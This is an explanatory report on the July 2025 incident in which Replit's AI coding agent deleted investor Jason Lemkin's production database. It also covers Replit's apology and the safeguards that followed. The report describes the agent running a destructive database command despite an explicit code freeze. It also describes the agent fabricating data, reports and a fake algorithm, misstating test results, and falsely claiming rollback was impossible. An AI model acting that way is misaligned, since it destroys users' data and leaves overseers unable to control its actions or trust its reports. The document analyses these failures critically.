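# Replit's response after its coding agent deleted a user's production database in July 2025

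## Replit, its coding agent and the user's app

In July 2025 an AI coding agent sold by the American company Replit deleted the production database, which holds an app's real data, of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. According to his company, SaaStr, the deleted data consisted of 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then wrote in its chat window, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin described the events on X as they happened. Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, announced technical safeguards and promised a written account of the failure.

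### What Replit sells

Masad and his wife, the designer Haya Odeh, founded Replit in 2016. According to Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, Replit began as a website where beginners could run code in a browser without installing anything. Its product is still a browser workspace, but users no longer have to write the code. They type what the app should do, and Replit supplies the code, the computer that runs it, the public address and the database.

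A user may hardly notice the database, because Replit now gives every app one by default, and its AI creates the schema (the tables, their columns and the rules on them) and writes the code that stores and fetches data. About two months before the incident, in a "safety and security" release, Replit had added a way to ask the AI for a database, so that builders could leave the details to it. Publishing is similarly easy. In his first post about the product, on 12 July, Lemkin wrote on SaaStr that he could describe an app, let Replit do part of the testing and push the result to production "all in one seamless flow".

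In *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs* (Albergotti, 2025), Masad says that a customer without Replit would have to pay for an AI model, rent a server from Amazon, then install the programming tools on it. "Already, most people are just gone at this point," he says. Replit instead supplies the AI system, runs the machine it works on and keeps both the database and the backups, so a fault in how those parts fit together is nearly always Replit's to fix.

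### How the agent works

Replit launched its coding agent, Replit Agent, in September 2024. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and also runs commands, in a loop, with little human input between steps. At its centre is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file or query a database by itself. Ordinary software around it does that, and one turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

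1. The software gives the model the user's request, together with the conversation so far and the deployer's standing instructions.
2. The model produces a command, for example a query to the database.
3. The software runs the command in the user's workspace.
4. The software adds the output to the text, and the model takes in the longer text and produces the next command.

The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of a command. The agent can run dozens of commands before the user sees anything. For example, if someone asks for a page that lists every company in the app, the agent might look through the app's files, query the table of companies, get an error, alter the table, query again and then write the page.

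Each command depends on the results of earlier ones, so a single misleading result can make the rest of the run go wrong. An empty query result looks the same whether the table has no rows or the query was wrong. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent's later explanation of the deletion involved such empty results. The user's orders reach the model as more text, which makes some commands more likely and others less likely. Whether a command works once the software runs it depends on the agent's access, so an agent that has a database's password and permission to delete its data can do so.

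Replit's agent ran on a model that another company had built. Replit had been building its own models and hoped that its records of how people write software would give it an edge. Albergotti writes that it dropped that plan after Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real faults in existing software. Replit was therefore a deployer, a company that uses a model in a product, whether or not it trained the model. Masad told Poyar that by mid-2025 no other Google Cloud customer used Anthropic's models more, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

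Replit's *May 23, 2025* (2025), a notice to users, announced that Agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4. In Lemkin's case, The Stack reported, the agent used a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Users at the time had no easy way to check such things. In *When Claude 4.0?*, a thread on Replit's user forum from that May, one person complained that Agent did not display its model and that, when asked, it had answered "Opus 3". Another got "Sonnet 3.5". Replies in the same thread put Agent on version 4 already. A language model has no gauge from which to read off facts about the system it runs in, and unless somebody puts those facts into its text it tends to produce a plausible answer. (Users have been able to choose the agent's main model themselves since Replit (2026) added a control for it in July 2026.)

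In a product like this, each company is responsible for the part it controls. Anthropic's training shaped which commands the model was inclined to produce, while Replit decided which commands its software would run, on which data and with whose permission. In January 2025, Albergotti judged that Replit's advantage lay in the software around the model, since any competitor could rent the same model from Anthropic. That software also gave an agent working on a half-built app access to live data.

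### The customers Replit wanted

In June 2025, Masad announced that Replit had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, up from $10 million at the end of 2024, according to SaaStr's *The $10M-$100M ARR Sprint*. Annual recurring revenue is current subscription income projected over a year. An outside estimate, Sacra's *Replit at $106M ARR*, put the figure at $106 million, with 175,000 paying customers, up from 15,000 a year earlier. Replit had halved its staff to about 65 people by January.

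Many of the apps were toys or trials, but Masad told Poyar that of the more than two million apps the agent had made in six months, 100,000 were running in production with people using them. That is only about one in twenty, but it is enough that Replit had little reason to think it unusual for its agent to encounter a live database.

Much of the growth came from people who do not program. "We don't care about professional coders anymore," Masad told Albergotti. These users took up vibe coding, which means describing software in ordinary language and letting an AI write the code. TechTarget and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) both quote Replit's slogan, "the safest place for vibe coding". The Register also reported that Replit promoted the story of an operations manager "with 0 coding skills" whose software had saved his company $145,000.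 In May 2025 Masad told Semafor that some founders who had gone three months without hiring a developer had said to him, "We think of Replit as our CTO." Masad himself was more cautious and thought that running a whole company without engineers might be a year or 18 months away.

These claims affect how much of the blame falls on the user. The Stack was unsympathetic to Lemkin and suggested that he should have read the manual, which did explain how to undo the agent's work. That would be a fair complaint against a professional developer, who would also have asked on the first day whether the test and live versions of the app shared a database. Someone who has been led to believe that no coding skill is needed would not know to ask this. SaaStr partly accepts the blame, listing as its own fault that it never thought the two would be the same. But a company that advertises safety to people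 who cannot code takes on responsibility for considering that question on their behalf.

Replit kept growing after the incident. Platformer reported that by August 2026 investors had valued the company at $9 billion, and that it claimed more than 50 million users and expected to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. In November Replit (2026) launched Missions, in which a swarm of agents works towards a goal, such as winning a firm's first ten large customers, within a budget the user sets.

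### Lemkin, SaaStr and the matchmaking app

SaaStr runs an online community and events for entrepreneurs who build companies selling "software as a service" (SaaS), which customers rent over the web. Lemkin founded SaaStr and invests in SaaS companies. Nolan's article opens by calling him a software engineer, but SaaStr's accounts present the exercise as building "without a developer", which makes him very nearly the customer Replit wanted. He did know the software business well, and the 12 July post already warns that making a prototype fit for commercial use "is different".

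Lemkin's first project on Replit was a rough copy of an existing AI product, made for fun. His second, the app whose database the agent deleted, was meant to be something people would pay for. After two and a half days and $200 in charges, he estimated that it was 5 to 10 per cent finished. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* describes it as a matchmaking platform for founders and the vice-presidents (senior managers) they hire, drawing on SaaStr's own data and contacts. Fast Company, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, described it as a front end (the screens a visitor sees) for a database of business contacts. Lemkin built the app entirely on Replit and kept its data in Replit's database. These accounts don't mention a second copy controlled by another company.

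Lemkin later called the project too ambitious. He could not debug the matching algorithm, and when it seemed to work, he could not tell whether it did. He also concluded that the app was too insecure to launch even if everything else had gone well. He kept using Replit, though, and within a few months SaaStr had rebuilt its main AI site there, with 15,000 to 20,000 visitors a month.

In the statement that NDTV reproduces, Masad wrote that the agent had deleted data "from the production database". The Stack objected to the word "production" because it considered the app a quickly made pet project. It seems right that the app was not important, since it was days old and its builder thought it far from done. But "production" has a technical meaning, and whether it applies to the database does not depend on how many people would miss the app.

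### Development, production and the other terms

Lemkin's app used a single database for both production and development. A production database serves the published site and holds its real data. If a bakery that takes orders online lost its production database, it would lose its customers' orders. The builder uses a development database while changing and testing the site, so it can hold made-up orders that the bakery can safely lose. Software teams normally keep the two separate so that a mistake in testing damages only test data.

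A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the software. Shops often impose one on their online checkout in the weeks before Christmas, when a new fault would cost more than any improvement could earn. A conventional team can enforce a freeze by withdrawing people's permission to publish changes, whereas Lemkin's was an instruction typed to the agent.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a project, and Replit makes one automatically at intervals while the agent works. Replit calls returning to a checkpoint a rollback, which undoes only what came after that checkpoint. According to the documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback reverses edits by the user or the AI, database changes and the conversation with the agent together.

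A postmortem is a written account of what happened in a failure, why it happened, and what will change. If a restaurant gives forty guests food poisoning, a useful postmortem would include which fridge failed, when the food got too warm, why nobody noticed, and what the kitchen now does differently. An apology and a refund are decent things to offer, but they don't provide that information. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and, in the same sentence, promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened and how we can better respond to it".

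## What happened from 12 to 20 July 2025

Lemkin numbered his days on Replit in his posts, which helps to date the events. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* puts Day 4 on 13 July and Day 8 on 17 July, so Day 1 was 10 July and Day 9 was 18 July. The Register dates the same posts a day later, probably because of time zones. For example, it puts the "Day 7" post on 17 July, while Landymore's *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible* puts it on 16 July.

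### The first eight days

Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, dates the first posts on X to 11 July, when Lemkin gave himself 30 days to build a working app. SaaStr's blog post *Vibe Coding Is the Future, But Roll Your Own?*, which The Register dates to 12 July, is enthusiastic about the tool but sceptical about what it can replace. Lemkin called clicking "Deploy" a "pure dopamine hit", but wrote that nobody without engineers would replace a major business application with even a week of vibe coding. He said he would keep buying any software that had to work when his biggest customer called at three in the morning.

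By Day 7 he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used, at least since childhood. He wrote that three and a half days into his latest project, he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25-a-month plan, and had spent more than $200 the previous day. He expected to spend $8,000 a month at that rate, although $200 a day comes to about $6,000. "I'm not even mad about it," he added.

The agent may already have been damaging the app by then. According to Gil, by Day 4 it was trying to fix bugs by overwriting parts of the app without being asked, producing fake reports and replacing real database entries with fictional ones. It also wrote a second, fake algorithm to make the app look as if it worked. TechTarget and The Register mention invented data only from Day 8. If Gil's date is correct, the agent had corrupted some of the real data several days before the deletion, and a rollback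 to a late checkpoint would have restored the damaged version.

Lemkin's tone changed on Day 8, 17 July, when he wrote that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day". It had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and it had misreported the result of a unit test, a small program that checks whether one piece of the code works. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes one of these reports, in which the agent wrongly stated that almost all of the app's systems were working. Lemkin then had the agent write an apology and send it to Replit's team. He complained that the apology was "full of half truths, too", according to Athrappully (2025) in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* places the apology on Day 8, so it probably concerned the invented data and not the deletion.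 Lemkin still ended the day fairly positive. He liked the agent's writing and how it responded to ideas.

He later said in a LinkedIn video that the agent's inventions included a database of 4,000 fictional people. The agent had added these records, so they are not part of the data that was lost.

Lemkin also said he had told the agent something eleven times in capital letters, but accounts differ on what it was. The Register quotes the order from the LinkedIn video as "not to do this" and reports it just after the 4,000 fictional people. A Cybernews report collected in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, connects the remark with code changes Lemkin had not asked for. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts the eleven warnings among his instructions to respect the code freeze. Lemkin does not warn the agent eleven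 times specifically against deleting the database in any of these versions, although an order to change nothing would have covered it.

### The deletion and the recovery

On Friday 18 July, Day 9, Lemkin wrote on X that Replit had gone "rogue during a code freeze and shutdown" and deleted the entire database. He said he noticed when the app's batch processing (processing many records in one run) failed and he pressed the agent for a reason. In another post he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now".

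Gil dates the deletion to Day 8, and Athrappully dates it to Day 9. Tom's Hardware says only that Lemkin discovered it on Day 9, which is safer. Masad wrote that he contacted Lemkin "the moment I saw this on Friday morning", so the posts were up by then. The agent most likely deleted the data between Thursday's work and Friday morning, and Gil's date could be right if it happened late on Thursday. Neither Lemkin nor Masad gave an hour. The discovery date of 18 July is well supported.

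The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He believed it at first and wrote that he would never trust Replit again. Then he tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Register dates his post about the recovery to 19 July, and 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* also puts the recovery on the day after the deletion. The data was missing for a day or two at most.

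Accounts also conflict on who recovered the data. Nolan reported that Lemkin recovered it "manually", and Gil that Lemkin retrieved it himself. Fast Company, as quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, wrote that Replit "was able to recover Lemkin's data". Lemkin's own post supports the first version, since he describes a rollback that worked even though the agent had advised against it. But rollback is a Replit function that uses copies Replit keeps, so Fast Company was not exactly wrong, and "manually" would be misleading if it suggested that he retyped the records. Replit's staff may also have helped him, since Masad had been in touch from Friday, but none of these accounts mentions any help.

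Lemkin went back to work on the 19th, with less enthusiasm. On 20 July, by The Register's dates, he tried again to impose a freeze and failed. He had just posted that apps like Replit offer no way to enforce one when, "seconds after", the agent broke it again. He also found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database, and he concluded that the product was not ready for people without technical skills who wanted to build commercial software. None of the reports mentions any data lost in this second breach. Masad's public reply carries the same date, 20 July, in the copy that NDTV reproduces. (Gil has it on Monday, which was the 21st.)

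### What the agent deleted

Lemkin's posts about the deletion and Masad's statement both refer to a database. NDTV reported that the agent had deleted a "code base", and Gil's headline uses "Codebase", although the article beneath it describes a database. If the agent had deleted the code, the app would not have opened, whereas an app without its data opens but has nothing to show. The agent also changed code without permission, but that was a separate complaint.

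Tom's Hardware makes clear that the figures of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, just over 2,400 records in total, come from a message by the agent. SaaStr later repeated them as its own. Neither SaaStr nor Replit has published a count taken from the database, before or after the rollback. The agent was wrong about the rollback, so its figures may be wrong too, but they are probably about right because SaaStr had its data back by the time it repeated them and could have corrected them.

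By his own day count, Lemkin had been vibe coding for nine days when the agent deleted the database, so its claim to have "destroyed months of work" is certainly wrong. 80 Level nevertheless reported that he had spent months on the database, and CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* referred to weeks. Lemkin put his time at about 100 hours (Cybernews reports 80), which SaaStr and TechTarget describe as the time he had spent on the whole experiment. Heise online reports those hours as lost, but nothing suggests that the code he produced in that time disappeared with the data.

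Lemkin said the deleted data was real but the app was a demo, according to heise online. None of the reports describes a customer using the app, so "production" fits only in its technical sense, and The Stack had reason to doubt the term. But Nolan's headline refers to "a software company's database", which sounds like the system SaaStr used to run its business.

### The state of the evidence

Nearly everything known about these days comes from Lemkin: his posts on X, his screenshots of the chat, the LinkedIn video and SaaStr's later articles. The first reporters had no other source. The Register wrote of "what appear to be" Replit messages and asked the company for comment. Athrappully also asked, but had received no reply by publication. On 20 July, Masad confirmed the central claim in a post, saying that Replit's agent, working in development, had deleted data from the production database.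 He did not say when this happened, which command the agent used or how many records it deleted.

Lemkin's screenshots do name a command, but only in the agent's words. As 80 Level transcribes them, the agent wrote that it had run "npm run db:push" without permission because the database "appeared empty". It had thought this safe, it added, since Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". Drizzle is a programming library with which developers describe a database's tables in code. Its push command normally works in three steps:

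1. It reads the description of the tables in the app's code.
2. It compares that description with the tables that actually exist in the database.
3. It alters the database until the two match, which can destroy data if, for instance, a table exists in the database but not in the code.

If the comparison finds no difference, there is nothing to alter and the data should survive, so the agent's explanation is inconsistent as given. Perhaps "No changes detected" came from an earlier check and the later command did something else. Perhaps an earlier command had already wiped the database and the push did no harm. Or the agent may have described the sequence incorrectly. The agent's messages in the screenshots also seem to conflict about when the data was lost. In one, it wrote that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in and that something had since cleared the data, which suggests a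 loss between sessions. In another, it recalled that he had told it to stop when it was "already too late", which suggests a command that ran while he was watching.

Replit's server logs could settle this. Ordinary software writes a log as each command runs, recording the time and the result, and the database can keep a similar record of every instruction it carries out. The model writes its chat messages afterwards, and they may not match what happened. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* confuses the two when it reports that "the AI's own logs" confirmed an irreversible deletion. Lemkin had posted chat messages, and the deletion was reversible.

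Lemkin's full prompts are missing too, as The Stack pointed out. His screenshots show that replit.md, a file of standing instructions, contained the order "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", but they don't show everything he typed after that. If he later asked the agent to repair the failed batch job, for example, it would have had conflicting instructions, and the breach would look less like a simple failure to follow them. That would not excuse Replit, whose software let the command through in either case, but it would change what an engineer should learn from the episode. The exact model is also uncertain. The Stack reported a mix of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while heise online wrote that by this stage Lemkin was apparently using only Sonnet 4, because of cost and performance.

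SaaStr's later retellings are weaker evidence than the July posts. In its guide to vibe coding, SaaStr quotes what it calls "the exact message" from the agent, but the text begins with "JFC", an expletive Lemkin had used in his own post about the rollback. The wording also differs from the message that 80 Level transcribed. SaaStr also says in the guide that the project lasted a month instead of nine days, and it describes the data as "Thousands of entries. Gone" without mentioning that the rollback restored them.

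### The entries in the incident databases

Two public collections of AI failures list the case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates it to 18 July 2025 and qualifies most of its description with "reportedly". It correctly records that the agent was wrong to call a rollback impossible, and that this delayed the recovery. But its title includes the phrase "Leading to Loss of Production Data", and its description mentions "significant data loss" without adding that Lemkin got the data back. The entry is based on five news reports, which draw largely on the same posts by Lemkin and so add little independent support to one another.

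Some of its other details are questionable. It lists "end users of the SaaStr database" among those harmed, although no report has identified any. It names Replit as both developer and deployer of the system and leaves out Anthropic, which trained the model. An automatic classifier labeled the case an unintentional failure caused by a lack of capability or robustness, a more measured description than "rogue".

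The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the other collection. Its entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. It states that the agent's actions led to "permanent data loss and operational disruption". The data loss was not permanent, because the rollback worked. CPO Magazine made the same mistake with the word "irrevocably", as did Analytics India Magazine. The error probably came from the agent's own statement that nobody could undo the deletion, which Lemkin repeated in his first posts and corrected about a day later.

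The error also affects the OECD's classification. The entry gives permanent data loss as part of its reason for calling the episode an "incident", in which an AI system has caused harm, rather than a "hazard", in which it could have. The temporary loss of real data and the hours Lemkin spent dealing with it would better support the same label.

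## The apology and the promised changes

Masad answered Lemkin publicly on X on Sunday 20 July 2025, two days after first contacting him to offer help.

### Masad's post on X

Masad began by confirming that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He called this "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". The press described the post as an apology. The sentences that NDTV, Gil and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quote do not include the word "sorry". In them, however, Masad treats the failure as Replit's and does not dispute anything Lemkin had posted.

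An agent that obeyed a freeze nearly every time would not meet the standard of "should never be possible," because it could still delete data the rest of the time. Replit could meet that standard only by removing the agent's access to production data, which was the purpose of the first change on Masad's list.

Replit followed the post with two short articles on its blog. In the first, on 21 July, Replit introduced separate databases. The second, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, came out on 29 July and mentioned Lemkin's case by name. The last column of this table relies on Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), which condense both articles.

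| Promise | Masad's post, 20 July | Replit's blog by 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Begun | Available, at first as a beta for new apps |
| Staging environments | In preparation | No mention |
| One-click restore of a whole project | Already available | Listed as a new feature |
| Documentation search by the agent | Begun | Done |
| Planning or chat-only mode | In preparation | Still planned |
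| Refund for Lemkin | Promised | No mention |
| Postmortem | Promised | No mention |

Masad wrote that his staff had "started rolling out" the separate databases while working around the weekend. On the Monday, Replit released a beta version for new apps only. Existing apps, including Lemkin's, were to get the change automatically later. A weekend is very little time to design and build such a change, so Replit had probably been working on it before the agent deleted anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* presents the update as a consequence of the backlash. The backlash may have affected the release date, but it's less likely to have prompted the decision to build the update.

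The staging environments were further off, and Masad wrote only that they were "in the works". A staging environment is a private copy of the whole app where a team tests a new version before visitors see it.

The one-click restore already existed when Masad mentioned it, although Fortune (2025) and the San Francisco news site SFist both list better rollback among the changes. Masad used the present tense: "Thankfully, we have backups." Lemkin had already used the rollback by then, and before the incident Neon, a database company whose technology Replit uses, had described how Replit returns an app's code and data together to an earlier state. The 29 July article may have called the system new, or that may be Plushcap's wording.

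Masad came closest to explaining the agent's behavior when he wrote that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". He said Replit was rolling out a fix that would force the agent to search them. The lack of access could explain the agent's false statement that a rollback was impossible, but not the deletion. For the deletion, Masad only implied an explanation, which was that nothing separated the two databases. He did not address why the agent ran a command that changed the database after Lemkin had ordered it to change nothing.

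Masad offered the planning mode in response to complaints about the code freeze. He described it as a mode in which a user could discuss ideas with the agent "without risking your codebase". A user who switched back to ordinary building would again have only typed instructions to stop the agent from changing code. Some reporters overstated what the mode did. Tom's Hardware reported that a freeze command "should also actually stick" from then on.

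Masad didn't give an amount for the refund or specify how much of Lemkin's bill it would cover. Lemkin's extra charges had come to about $600 by Day 7, so the refund was probably small compared with the time he had put in. Replit was already repaying other customers that month because of a billing error. According to Plushcap, it had moved existing users from 2 July to a system that charges more for requests that take the agent more work, and on 11 July it miscalculated the charges of around 6 per cent of paying users. Masad's phrase "for the trouble" ties Lemkin's refund to the deletion. SaaStr's later article on Replit's response doesn't mention whether Lemkin received the money.

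The promise of a postmortem was loose as well. Masad undertook to conduct one, without giving a date or committing Replit to publish it.

### What Replit blamed

A Replit spokesperson gave a longer statement to The Cyber Express, the security news site that published *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025). The spokesperson said the main change was to keep development environments from ever reaching production systems. "Previously, this required manual configuration by the developer," the spokesperson said. According to the statement, Replit now managed the separation itself, and the agent could not modify production data "under any circumstance".

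The spokesperson probably made that last claim in the days after Masad's post, and if so, it was too broad. The beta covered new apps, but an existing app that still used one database for both purposes was as exposed as before. The spokesperson also said, as Masad had not, that Replit was securing the databases it supplied, but developers who connected the agent to outside systems had to set the access controls on those systems themselves.

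The remark about manual configuration is a milder version of Masad's admission, because it implies that part of the fault lies with developers who could have kept the agent away from live data but did not. The spokesperson likewise said that sandboxing, or confining the agent to the development environment, had "always been possible", and that Replit would now take "a more active role". But Lemkin's project had no developer, and Replit had advertised to people without one, so Masad's post is the better account of who was responsible.

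The spokesperson also called hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, "an ongoing battle" and said Replit was trying to reduce them with better prompts and reliable context. SFist reported that Replit attributed the agent's claim about the rollback to hallucination. This is compatible with Masad's explanation, since a model without the relevant documentation is more likely to produce a plausible but wrong answer. Neither Masad, in the passages the press quoted, nor the spokesperson named Anthropic or suggested that Replit had bought a faulty model. That was the right choice for a deployer, because Replit knew that models make such errors and had decided what this one could access.

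Kriti Goyal, a machine-learning engineer whom The Cyber Express also interviewed, said that besides the technical error, the agent had failed to follow instructions and to be truthful. She said ordinary software tests aren't designed to catch either of those failures. Separate databases reduce the harm an agent can do by ignoring instructions, but they don't make it more likely to follow them.

The statement ended by calling vibe coding "an exciting superpower" and saying that Lemkin had managed to "build and ship an entire app in just 10 days". Lemkin, however, thought the app was far from finished.

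Masad also gave an interview to Fast Company that week. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes the magazine's introduction, which describes the episode as "not a catastrophic software failure" and draws the lesson that vibe coders may overestimate or misunderstand what agents can do. This is the magazine's own judgement, and it puts more weight on the user's expectations than Masad did in his post. Lemkin's comments to Fortune suggest a limit to that lesson, since a user who understood the agent would still have been building on a single database. Lemkin said that all AIs "lie" and that, had he understood this better, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the lost data, but that "the same things would have happened" up to that point.

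### Reactions to the response

Lemkin was enthusiastic at first, replying to Masad on the same Sunday, "Mega improvements - love it!" Replit had announced the separate databases but had not yet released them, even for new apps. By The Register's dates, the agent also broke Lemkin's second freeze that Sunday. Two days later he wrote that he was "not even a fan at this point at all" of the company. He told Fortune that the changes were "good, important steps on a journey" and that vibe-coded apps were not yet ready for many commercial uses.

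SaaStr, the user's company, reviews each change in an undated article and gives Replit "kudos (mostly)". It thinks the separate databases would have prevented the deletion entirely. It is less sure about the documentation fix, saying that with it the agent would "presumably" describe the recovery options correctly. It welcomes the planning mode as a way to keep asking questions during a code freeze, but doubts that the mode would enforce the freeze. It considers this a problem with all vibe-coding products.

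SaaStr also asks for a person's explicit approval before the agent does anything destructive and for a full record of the agent's actions, neither of which was on Masad's list. Rotem Zach of the security company Silverfort similarly told CPO Magazine that agents should always pause for human authorisation. On 22 July, however, Replit released Queue, which lets users line up further requests while the agent is still working, so that it doesn't have to stop between tasks.

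Isolation should arguably come before approval. Someone who can't program can't judge whether a command such as "npm run db:push" is safe, and will probably approve everything after the twentieth request. If the agent can reach only test data, a careless approval can do little damage. But Replit should still have provided a readable record, which would have shown Lemkin what had deleted his data and when.

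Richard Bird, chief security officer at Singulr AI, told CPO Magazine that it was "unconscionable" for Replit to add separate databases and staging environments long after 30 million users had signed up. He also criticized Replit for presenting the separation as a fix, as though the problem had been unknown, and called the failure "a self-inflicted wound".

Bird's figure is accurate but somewhat misleading. First Round Review, an online magazine about start-ups, reported that Replit already had 30 million users about a month after the company unveiled Replit Agent in 2024. Nearly all of them must therefore have signed up for the older product, in which people wrote and ran their own code and there was no agent that could delete anything. A better guide to the number at risk in July 2025 is the roughly 100,000 apps that Masad said the agent had made and that people were using. A single database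 is also a reasonable default for a beginner's exercise, because a second one would only confuse the beginner.

Even so, most of Bird's argument still holds with the smaller number. By then, Replit had sold the agent for ten months and promoted it for commercial software. Keeping test data separate from live data was long-established practice. The spokesperson said that developers could already separate the two by hand, which shows that Replit understood the risk and had left customers to deal with it.

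The Stack faulted Lemkin for not reading the manual and praised Masad for responding graciously to what it called a social media storm in a "vibe-coded teacup". Lemkin more or less conceded to Fortune that he should not have believed what the agent told him about the rollback.

But two facts weaken The Stack's case. By Masad's account, the agent had no access to the proper documentation, and Replit's customers naturally took their questions to the agent. It's hard to blame a customer for not consulting a manual that the company had not connected to its own assistant. The manual also didn't make clear that rollback could help Lemkin. According to the passage The Stack quotes, a rollback "affects your entire development environment". Lemkin had lost a production database, so a careful reader could have concluded that the feature would not help him. It did help, because his development and production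 databases were the same. Even a clearer manual could only have told him how to recover, and The Stack doesn't point to any instruction in the manual that would have prevented the deletion.

### Lemkin's later use of Replit

Lemkin kept using Replit, although Tom's Hardware reported that he would not trust it with any further projects. In a 22 July post that SFist reproduces, he said he felt no loyalty to the company but that the app had advantages "for now, even now". His first reason was "I Know It". He had tried a leading competitor the day before.

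He was also optimistic about vibe-coding tools in general. The Stack quotes a post in which he noted that the vibe-coding version of Replit was only nine months old and predicted that such tools would be "awesome" in another six to nine months.

Lemkin's return to Replit and the rebuilding of SaaStr's main AI site there are only weak evidence that the safeguards worked. He would have stayed out of familiarity anyway, and he believed that competing products could not enforce a code freeze either. SaaStr still advised other businesses to use these tools for prototypes and non-critical applications, and to keep conventional methods for the systems they depend on. On the day he explained why he was staying, Lemkin posted his own rule that anyone who uses an agent must "100% understand what data they can touch", because the agent will touch it.

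## The shared database and its separation into two

The single database behind Lemkin's app was Replit's normal design. Replit acknowledged this in the opening words of its article announcing the separation, which the news aggregator PulseAugur carries.

### One database for building and publishing

A program reaches a database through a connection string, a line of text with the database's address and a password. Replit stores this string in a variable called DATABASE_URL, which the app's code looks up when it needs data. Before Replit split the database in two, the workspace and the published app used the same value, so both read and changed the same database. When a visitor signed up on the published site, the site added a row to a table of users. When the agent tested a new sign-up form in the workspace, the test added a made-up person to the same table. If the agent then deleted the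 made-up people with a command that removed too much, it could delete the visitor's row too.

This arrangement suits a new project but becomes risky once the app has real users. Harrison's *Looking at How Replit Agent Handles Databases* (November 2024) describes the agent creating a database at Neon and running migrations on it. A migration changes the schema of an existing database, for example by adding a column for phone numbers. With a single database, the app has the new column as soon as the agent adds it, and nobody needs to repeat the change in a second one. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of an article by Replit's Joe Thom, gives this simplicity as the old design's advantage and trouble at deployment as its risk.

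Copying an app didn't protect its database, though a cautious beginner might well try it. Under the old design, a copy made with Replit's "remix" feature kept the original's connection string, so both apps wrote to the same database. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, forum user jpascucci2 described remixing an accounting app to keep a large new feature away from its live beta testers. Believing the copy was isolated, the user made changes "almost recklessly", then found tables from the remix in the original app's database. The damage was limited to a few extra tables only because the new feature had mostly added things.

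### Warnings before the deletion

By 28 January 2025, users of Replit's forum were comparing ways to separate test and live data. One had opened an account with Neon, created a second database there and given its connection string to the agent, which set up the rest. Later in the same discussion, another user wrote that they hated how the agent ran migrations directly on the database. On 2 April, a third user, who had several live apps, said they relied on backups and quiet hours for peace of mind when using the agent.

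Some users had found the problem by accident. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, an undated thread that seems slightly older, a newcomer asked whether publishing an update would overwrite live data. The newcomer then signed up a test user in the workspace, saw the record appear in the live data and realised there was only one database. In *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, the builder of an online game wrote of "walking on eggshells" with each update because a bug could ruin a player's progress. Someone replied that Replit was rumoured to be working on a solution.

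Until then, users had two workarounds. They could keep live and test tables in separately named groups inside one database, as suggested by a reply in *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, which noted that Replit didn't directly support separation. That would prevent some accidents, but the agent would still have the password to both groups. Users could also rent a second database, which gave real separation if they set it up correctly. jpascucci2 tried this with a guide, but at the second step the agent deleted the existing database. The user recovered it and postponed the attempt. The manual configuration that Replit's spokesperson later mentioned was therefore possible, but too difficult for many of the customers Replit was advertising to.

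Nine weeks before Lemkin's data disappeared, Replit announced that it would separate development and production databases. Plushcap lists an article titled "Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding" under 15 May 2025, with a summary that includes the statement that Replit "is introducing dev/prod separation for databases". That wording comes from the summary and may be firmer than Replit's own, and "is introducing" could describe a plan. Replit's list of features in its "safety and security" release of 16 May doesn't include the separation, which did not reach users until 21 July.

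According to the same summary, Replit was also restricting the agent at the operating-system level so it could not accidentally erase key files. Replit had therefore already considered that its agent might delete something important, and it protected the files before the data. This and the May announcement support Richard Bird's complaint that the problem was not new to Replit.

The delay has a reasonable explanation. Once an app has two databases, someone has to copy each schema change from one to the other without damaging the live data. Most of Replit's customers could not do that themselves, and building software to do it for them takes time. But in the meantime, Replit could have warned users when they first published an app that the agent would keep working on the same data as the app's visitors.

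### Two databases and two connection strings

According to Replit's current guide, *Development and production databases*, every app starts with a development database, and Replit creates the production database when the user first publishes, provided the development one contains data. Both environments still use a variable called DATABASE_URL, but it now points to the development database in the workspace, including the agent's sessions, and to the production database in the published app. Because the variable has the same name in both, the builder doesn't have to change any code.

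The command Lemkin's agent had named was "npm run db:push". If an agent ran it in a workspace today, the command would read DATABASE_URL and change the development database, and visitors to the published app would notice nothing.
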